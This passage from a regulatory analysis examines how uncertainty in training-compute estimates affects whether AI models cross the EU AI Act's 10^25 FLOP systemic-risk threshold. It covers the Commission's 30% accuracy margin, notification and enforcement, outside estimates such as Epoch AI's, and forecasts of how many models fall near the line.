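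The model's compute is close enough to 10^26 FLOP that the estimation method could also change whether it crosses California's threshold. Suppose the developer calculated pre-training compute as 6 × P × D, which leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues estimate that this omits about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding 6% to the pre-training figure gives 9.54 × 10^25, and reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.004 × 10^26, just above the threshold even without counting compute for synthetic data.

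## How the European guidelines treat error and models near the line

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the European Commission's guidelines set an accuracy standard for compute estimates. Providers may use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission also expects them to document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainties.

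The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, for example after a court ruling or experience with enforcement. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the original version from July 2025.

### How the 30% margin works

The margin is 30% of the reported estimate, not of the true total. A provider that reports an estimate R should therefore believe that the true total is between 0.7R and 1.3R. If that range includes 10^25 FLOP, the estimate can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. This is the case for estimates from

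10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

to

10^25 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest total within the margin | Highest total within the margin | Side of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | Either |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

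This uncertain zone reaches 43% above the threshold but only 23% below it, because the margin grows with the estimate. If the Commission had defined the margin as 30% of the true total, the zone would run from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates are hard to make, for example before training is complete. It doesn't set a tighter margin for estimates made after training, when the provider has logs of the run.

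The 30% margin applies to the overall total, so the estimate for a small part of it can be much less accurate. Suppose a provider estimates 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, accurate to 5%, and 9 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^24. If pre-training took 5% more than estimated, reinforcement learning could have taken 3.2 × 10^24, over three times its estimate, and the total would still be within 30%. The true total would then be 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

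A wrong assumption about utilisation can use up the whole 30% margin, even if a provider counts its chips and hours perfectly. If the provider assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, its estimate is within the margin only if real utilisation was between 35% and 65%. Beam's pre-training ran at about 20%, well below that range.

Providers that haven't measured their utilisation may be unable to meet the standard. The highest total that a single estimate can cover within the margin is 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.86 times the lowest. If a provider knows only that its utilisation was in the typical range of 20% to 60% given by Erben and colleagues, the highest possible total is three times the lowest, so no single estimate covers both. With Epoch AI's narrower range of 30% to 50%, an assumption of about 40% would just meet the standard.

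Two acceptable estimates of the same run can differ by at most the same factor of 1.86. The average gap of 1.4 between the hardware-based and architecture-based methods is within this limit. The two estimates for Model H, the Commission's example, differ almost tenfold, so at least one must be wrong by more than 30%.

Because providers can choose their estimation method, the 30% margin gives them some room to choose the result. Suppose the architecture-based estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based one is 1.2 × 10^25. If the true total is anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, both estimates are accurate to within 30%. A provider that picked the lower figure because it was lower would not be using its best judgement, but this could be hard to prove, since the Commission doesn't require a second estimate.

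The phrase "best judgement" also makes the standard partly subjective. A provider whose estimate turns out to be 40% too low may still have had good reason to think it was accurate. The provider's documentation would let the Commission tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one.

### Estimating, notifying and monitoring

Providers should estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold. If it doesn't, they should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's development and notify the Commission once they know the total has met or will meet the threshold.

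The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. Providers send it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The two-week notification period can start well before a model passes the threshold. Suppose a provider plans to use 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't notify. A month into training, it decides to add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the expected total to 1.04 × 10^25. It now knows the model will exceed the threshold, so it has two weeks from that decision to notify, even if the extra training is months away.

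At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 42% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the two weeks allowed for notification. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in a little over three days. A provider that found a mistake in its estimate partway through such a run could finish training before the notification was due.

Totals of 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP both round to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures, but the presumption applies only to the second. Providers should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold. The rounding error is at most 5%, much less than the 30% margin.

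### Which figure decides

Under Article 51(2), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the presumption applies when the computation "used for" a model's training is greater than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of anyone's estimate. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, the estimate meets the Commission's standard of accuracy, but the model is still above the threshold.

The 30% margin therefore sets how accurate an estimate must be and is not a tolerance around the threshold. A provider with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can't ignore the threshold just because the true figure might be 8.4 × 10^24. The Commission also doesn't say that an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP protects a provider.

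The European Commission gives two tests for notification, which can conflict near the threshold. Under the first, a provider has to notify if its estimate meets the threshold, and an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't. Under the second, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. With a margin of 30%, the actual total could be as high as 1.24 × 10^25, so a cautious provider might conclude that it has to notify. The guidelines contain no rule for choosing between the two tests.

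The Act's notification deadline adds to the problem, because the two weeks can also start when the model meets the threshold. Read literally, the Act makes a provider late two weeks after it unknowingly passes the threshold, even though it had no reason to notify.

The risk of a fine is smaller than this suggests, because Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A provider with a careful, well-documented estimate has a good defence against both charges, and a much stronger one than a provider that never measured its utilisation or never added up its synthetic data.

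A provider can notify as a precaution, but this has drawbacks. The notification should contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which a provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 doesn't have. The provider would also be accepting duties that may not apply to it. It may be better to contact the AI Office informally during training, as the Commission encourages. The provider could then explain its estimate and get a view before the model is on the market, though an informal view wouldn't bind the courts.

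The 30% margin also applies to estimates for the 10^23 criterion, where the uncertain zone runs from 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23 FLOP. Two of the Commission's eight example models, B and C, are in this zone, and Model A, at 7.5 × 10^22, is just below it. An error matters less here because the criterion is only a rule of thumb. The Commission's FAQ on the Act describes the 10^23 criterion in terms of cumulative compute, whereas the guidelines use the narrower count. A small developer that generates a lot of its own data could therefore meet the criterion under one definition but not the other.

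The test for companies that modify someone else's model has a much wider zone of uncertainty because it compares two estimates. If each estimate could be off by up to 30%, and the errors could go in opposite directions, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.86 times the reported one. When the reported ratio is between 18% and 62%, the true ratio could therefore be on either side of the one-third line. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, so it would be inside that zone if another company had done it.

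### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notification that the model doesn't present systemic risk. The main way is to show that it doesn't match the most advanced models, using benchmark results, or forecasts of those results if training isn't finished. The European Commission strongly advises providers to include other information, such as the model's architecture and size, the amount of training data and the tools it will use.

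This option is most useful to providers just above the threshold. In judging whether a model is among the most advanced, the Commission considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 starts with a better case than one at 5 × 10^25. The Commission also doesn't treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. As other developers release stronger models, a provider near the threshold should find it easier to show that its own isn't among the most advanced.

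The provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't help, because the Commission considers that a model still presents the risks its mitigations address. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

The European Commission says that, in its decision, it may take into account uncertainties in the provider's information and set conditions for reconsidering the case. It may also consider new information that arrives after the notification. This helps providers that notify before training, when they can only forecast the model's capabilities.

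The procedure is less suited to correcting a mistake in the compute estimate itself. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission at an estimated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, then recalculates using measured utilisation and gets 9.3 × 10^24. Its model was probably never above the threshold, so the provider shouldn't need to prove anything about capabilities. But the guidelines describe no way to withdraw a notification. The provider would presumably send the Commission the corrected figure as new information, with the supporting logs.

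Even after a successful challenge, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information was substantially incomplete or wrong. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP isn't among the most advanced, and the provider then adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This raises the total by over 50% and may have greatly improved the model, so the provider would probably have to notify again.

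### Designation by the Commission

A model whose estimated compute is below the threshold can still face the heavier duties. The Commission can designate it as a model with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so it could designate a capable AI agent trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

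This power limits the damage when a provider's estimate is too low. If a model is dangerous enough to warrant action, the Commission can act without proving that the model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 9 × 10^24. But it would have to prove its case from the model's capabilities or impact instead, and the presumption is meant to avoid that work.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and didn't. The main difference between these routes is when the duties start:

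| Situation | When the systemic-risk duties start | How they can end |
|---|---|---|
| The model is above 10^25 FLOP and the provider notifies | When the model meets the condition | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments |
| The model is above 10^25 FLOP and the provider fails to notify | When the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out later | The guidelines set out no separate procedure |
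| The model is at or below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission designates it for its capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider | The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP in January, but its provider estimates the total at 9 × 10^24. In September, the Commission asks for the training records and finds the mistake. The duties have applied since January, so the provider has missed eight months of risk assessments and any incident reports that were due. If the Commission had designated the same model for its capabilities, the duties would have started in September.

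Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so a release in late 2026 may still get this later deadline. Outsiders often can't tell whether a release qualifies, because developers don't always disclose which pre-training run a new version came from.

### How the Commission can check an estimate

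The Commission mostly relies on providers to report their own compute. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold doesn't send a notification, so the Commission may never see the calculation. It can ask for the model's technical documentation, which covers the development process. But providers of open-source models below the threshold don't have to keep that documentation for the authorities. The Commission could therefore lack the records it would want for checking an open-source model estimated at just below 10^25 FLOP.

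The enforcement powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 also let it demand information from providers. Stan notes that refusing to answer can itself lead to a fine. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had raised that option in connection with specific incidents.

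Of these powers, requesting information is the most useful for checking compute, because the Commission needs the provider's records of chips, hours, measured utilisation and tokens. With those records, it could repeat the calculation by both methods. Testing a model shows what it can do, and its weights show how many parameters it has, but neither shows how many tokens the developer trained it on, how much synthetic data the developer discarded, or how many steps of reinforcement learning the training took.

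The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the new powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as subjects of the requests and reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies.

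A provider near the threshold should therefore have its estimate ready, along with the assumptions behind it. An undocumented figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be hard to defend a year later, when the engineers who produced it may have left and the company may have deleted the cluster logs.

The Commission can also learn about a wrong estimate from other people. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. An engineer who knows that utilisation was 45%, not 30%, may be a better source than any test of the finished model.

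In November 2026, The Future Society and two other non-profit organisations, together with members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

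Staffing may be part of the problem. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those staff also have to assess cyberattack risks, incidents and safety plans, so they must fit compute estimates around more urgent work. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

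For most models, the Commission doesn't need to verify training compute precisely. If a developer trains on a cluster of 100,000 chips for three months, a rough calculation shows that the model is far above 10^25 FLOP. Checking a reported figure of 9 × 10^24 is much harder, because the Commission would have to find an error of about 11% in the provider's own records.

### The review of the 10^25 threshold

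The uncertain zone would move if the Commission changed the threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to update the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or chips. It can do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The law sets no date, so the Commission has a lot of discretion over when an update is necessary.

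Governments and experts had asked for a change to the threshold before the rules applied. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

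Progress since then has been slow. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, behind the rules on enforcement procedure. The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which could have reduced the reliance on compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and the threshold was still 10^25 in early December.

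A higher threshold would free many models from the presumption, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty near the threshold. With a 30% margin of error, a model whose estimated compute is between about 77% and 143% of the threshold could be on either side of it, wherever the threshold is set. A change could affect existing models such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and about 4.1 × 10^25 with attention included.

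| Threshold (FLOP) | Uncertain zone (FLOP) | Position of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (current) | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | Above the zone |
| 3 × 10^25 (hypothetical) | 2.3 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 | Inside the zone |
| 5 × 10^25 (hypothetical) | 3.85 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^25 | Just below the zone by the simple formula, inside it with attention |
| 10^26 (hypothetical) | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 | Below the zone |

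If the threshold were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, whether the estimate alone could show that the model was below it would depend on how Meta counts attention. The Commission could reduce such problems by choosing a threshold that few existing models are close to, but developers would soon train new models, and some might plan their runs to finish just below it.

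## How likely an estimate is to fall on the wrong side

The European guidelines accept estimates that are up to 30% off, so even an acceptable estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. This is more likely the closer the estimate is to the threshold and the larger its error could be. Providers can keep the error small because they have the training logs, but outsiders have to work from whatever providers have published.

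### How Epoch AI estimates compute from outside

Several of the studies above rely on Epoch AI's database of AI models. If a developer hasn't published a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design or the chips used. Each record has a confidence label, which corresponds to a 90% interval.

| Label | Error in either direction | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
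| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

An estimate for an ordinary language model can still be "Confident" if only utilisation is unknown. Further gaps add uncertainty. For example, the developers of the medical model MedBERT reported a week of training on one chip but not the number format, which could change the compute by a factor of four. "Speculative" estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time. The label describes the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute estimate is sometimes more certain than its label suggests.

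Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but the AI Act's cumulative total includes it. A model can therefore appear below 10^25 FLOP in the main column even though its legal total exceeds that threshold.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models shared on Hugging Face, assumes much smaller errors. It varies FLOP by 30%, hardware efficiency by 20% and the carbon intensity of electricity by 10%, and attributes about 66% of the uncertainty in emissions to FLOP. That share mostly follows from the assumed errors. Variance grows with the square of the error, and the squares of 30, 20 and 10 are in the ratio 9:4:1, so FLOP accounts for 9/14, or about 64%, of the variance. The result is therefore not evidence that outsiders can estimate compute to within 30%.

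### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Some developers publish neither a model's size nor its training time. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, so Epoch AI works backwards from the scores:

1. Collect benchmark scores for the model in question and for models with known compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
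3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score.
4. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

The known models have to be at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the undisclosed ones probably are too.

To test the method, the researchers left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.

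| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Qwen-2.5 72B is below the European threshold, but its benchmark scores put it above.

Five of the seven estimates in the test were too high. One likely reason is that training methods keep improving, so a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Curves fitted to models a year older could overstate a new model's compute by the same factor. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

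It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when answering, which may change how their scores relate to training compute. Reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so benchmarks are now less useful for estimating their training compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use benchmark scores to spot-check models reported as clearly below the threshold. This could catch a provider that reports 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 5 × 10^25. Near the threshold, it would produce many false alarms, as it would have for Qwen-2.5 72B.

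### The models nearest the thresholds

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP contains 33 models, eight of which have no compute figure. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, is on the list because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train, and because OpenAI had more computing power. Another 22 models not on the list are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The count is therefore 25 if it includes only models with compute figures, 33 if it includes the whole list, and up to 55 if it also includes the doubtful models.

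Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Published counts differ partly because they come from different months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024.

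Epoch AI's forecasts also depend on definitions. They cover only "notable" models, such as those with record results or many users, and count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. They leave out notable models without a compute estimate, and only 44 of the 70 notable models in 2023 had one.

These counts differ from the number of models with legal duties. Kumar and Manning note, for example, that the AI Act wouldn't apply to a model available only in China. But the counts also leave out companies that could become providers by modifying existing models.

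Nine of the 25 models with figures are between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4 |
| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and rental prices |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
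| GLM-4 (0116) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

Some of these estimates would cross the threshold if their assumptions changed slightly. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud company's rental price to get the chip-hours. If Mistral paid a fifth more per hour, it bought fewer hours and the estimate falls to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold.

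Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch instead recorded 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and so probably used at least as much compute. But better data or training methods could also explain the improvement.

Outsiders seldom learn how accurate these estimates are. The nearest thing to a developer's correction in Epoch AI's list is Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25. The whole range is above the European threshold of 10^25, but it extends up to the American threshold of 10^26.

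Several models are also within a factor of two of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4 are at 5 × 10^25, Llama 4 Behemoth is at 5.2 × 10^25 on a preliminary estimate, and GPT-4.5 is at 6.4 × 10^25. Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, is the hardest to place because its probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or half to twice the threshold.

Newer models don't always use more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI departed with GPT-5 from its usual pattern of increasing compute about 100-fold each generation. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26 FLOP.

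### A simple error model

The chance that an estimate is on the wrong side of a threshold depends on the ratio between the estimate and the threshold and on the typical size of the error. Most errors in compute estimates multiply the total by some factor. For example, assuming twice the true utilisation doubles the estimate. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the logarithm of the true compute is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate, which makes an overestimate by a factor of two as likely as an underestimate by a factor of two.

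Let E be the estimate, T the threshold, and *f* the factor such that the true value has a 95% chance of being between E ÷ *f* and E × *f*. In a normal distribution, 95% of values are within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so

standard deviation = ln(*f*) ÷ 1.96

distance to the threshold = ln(T ÷ E) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25, and the 95% range is a factor of 2 in either direction. If the natural log of the true compute is normally distributed around the log of the estimate, its standard deviation is ln(2) ÷ 1.96 = 0.354. The threshold is ln(1.25) = 0.223 above the estimate on this scale, or 0.63 standard deviations, so there is a 26% chance that the true compute is above 10^25.

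| Estimate (FLOP) | 95% range a factor of 1.3 | 95% range a factor of 2 | 95% range a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | Near zero | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 5 × 10^24 | Near zero | 2.5% | 11% |
| 7 × 10^24 | 0.4% | 16% | 26% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| 9 × 10^24 | 22% | 38% | 43% |

The same chances apply to estimates above the threshold. An estimate of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP is as likely to fall on the wrong side as one of 8 × 10^24, because both differ from the threshold by a factor of 1.25.

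A provider can be 95% sure that its model is below the threshold if its estimate is no more than about 8 × 10^24 FLOP with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, 5.6 × 10^24 with a factor of 2, or 4 × 10^24 with a factor of 3. Reducing the factor from 3 to 1.3 therefore lets a provider train with about twice as much compute and still be confident that the presumption doesn't apply.

Outside estimates are often less certain than any column in the table assumes. Under Epoch AI's 90% intervals, a model estimated at 5 × 10^24 has a 15% chance of really being above 10^25 if the estimate is labeled "Confident", 31% if it is "Likely" and 37% if it is "Speculative". For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average benchmark error of a factor of 2.2 implies a chance of about 30% that the model is really below 10^25. If all nine models in the table of near-threshold estimates had a 95% range of a factor of 2 or 3, about three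 of them would probably be below the threshold.

The error model assumes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose an outsider assumes 50% utilisation and gets 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% range of a factor of 2. The model gives a 26% chance that the true value is below the 10^25 threshold. If large runs of that kind average 40% utilisation, the estimate should have been 10^25 FLOP, and the chance is 50%.

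The error model also does not account for there being more small models than large ones. This makes an estimate of 8 × 10^24 more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model than an underestimate of a larger one. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026. If the number of models falls with size at that rate around the threshold, the chance that a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 is really above 10^25 drops from 35% to about 25% for a factor of 3, and from 26% to 21% for a factor of 2. The correction would be weaker if developers planned their runs to finish just below the threshold, since there would be more models there than the trend suggests.

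### Why better logs don't settle what counts

The error model covers measurement error but not disputes over which compute belongs in the total. For example, it is unclear under the European guidelines whether the compute used to filter web text with a model counts. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2.2 × 10^24 on filtering. The total is 8 × 10^24 if filtering doesn't count and 1.02 × 10^25 if it does. The table gives the chance that the true total is above 10^25 under each reading, and the chance if both readings are equally likely to be right.

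| 95% range of the estimate | Filtering doesn't count | Filtering counts | Readings equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 5% | 56% | 30% |
| Factor of 1.05 | Near zero | 79% | 39% |
| Factor of 1.01 | Near zero | Near 100% | 50% |

With better logs, the provider becomes almost certain under each reading whether the model is over the threshold. But it becomes less certain overall, because the chance that the model is over moves towards 50%, which is the chance that the Commission or a court will count the filtering.

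In this example the disputed compute adds 27.5%, slightly less than the Commission's 30% margin, but other disputes are much larger. In the earlier distillation example, including the teacher's forward passes multiplies the total by 3.7. For a mixture-of-experts model built from ten equally large models, the Commission's total is ten times the one Erben and colleagues propose, and better logging could not reduce that gap.

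Outsiders who estimate compute from company spending have a related problem. Epoch AI notes that its figures for OpenAI's research and development compute cover experiments as well as final training runs. The figures come from projections in the news outlet The Information, which divided the 2024 cost into $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", but it isn't clear what that division means. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI researcher Josh You says that the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". The Commission lets providers leave out exploratory research, so an outsider who converted all of this spending into FLOP would overstate the legal total, perhaps by a lot.

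### How many models are likely to be affected

Three forecasts give some idea of how many models will pass the thresholds.

| Forecast | Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 | – |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
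| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | – | Over 200 (60 to 500) |

Erben and colleagues' range is too wide to be much use for planning. They still expected the number to strain the regulator, and they recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They allocate 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divide that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their method reproduces the model counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but this is a weak test because they fitted it to data from the same years.

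Epoch AI instead projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many models will be close to that size. The two forecasts for the turn of 2027 are similar, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, but both use Epoch AI's database and so share its gaps.

The number of errors near the European threshold depends on how many new models are close to 10^25. The differences between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts give about 15 new models between 10^25 and 10^26 each year from 2026 to 2028. If those models are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and the spread continues just below 10^25, about four a year will be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, where the Commission's 30% margin leaves it unclear which side of the threshold a model is on.

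Most of those four will still have estimates on the correct side. Adding up the chances from the error model over all the new models gives the expected number on the wrong side each year:

| 95% range of the estimates | Models on the wrong side of 10^25 per year |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Factor of 2 | 1.9 |
| Factor of 3 | 3.0 |

These figures are probably too low. Smaller models are less likely to be notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. If the notable share falls as low around 10^25 FLOP, the real numbers would be about twice as high. The forecasts also leave out models that one company builds by further training another company's model, such as Cursor's Composer 2. Even so, the likely number is a handful a year, compared with the 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning's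 medians imply for 2026.

### The argument that thresholds work in tenfold steps

Erben and colleagues argue that a twofold error matters little because thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences. The error model provides a way to test this argument. In their example, the estimate is above the European threshold both before and after doubling, but the same error would move an estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold, to 1.2 × 10^25.

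A reasonably good estimate that is far from the threshold is unlikely to fall on the wrong side. If the 95% range is a factor of 3 in either direction, a model estimated at ten times the threshold has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being below it. If the same estimate has Epoch AI's "Speculative" label, the chance is about one in seven.

Their argument is also stronger from the regulator's side than from the provider's. They want thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model at 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 is around fifty times smaller and unlikely to be among them. They add that classification by compute doesn't have to be perfect, since the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. A wrong estimate near 10^25 would therefore probably do little damage to the law's purpose, but it still determines whether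 the systemic-risk duties apply to the provider.

Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would greatly reduce the number of models above it but probably not the number near it. Kumar and Manning's medians also imply about 15 new models a year between 10^26 and 10^27 from 2026 to 2028. The expected number of wrong classifications would be about the same as at 10^25, although the errors would affect different companies.

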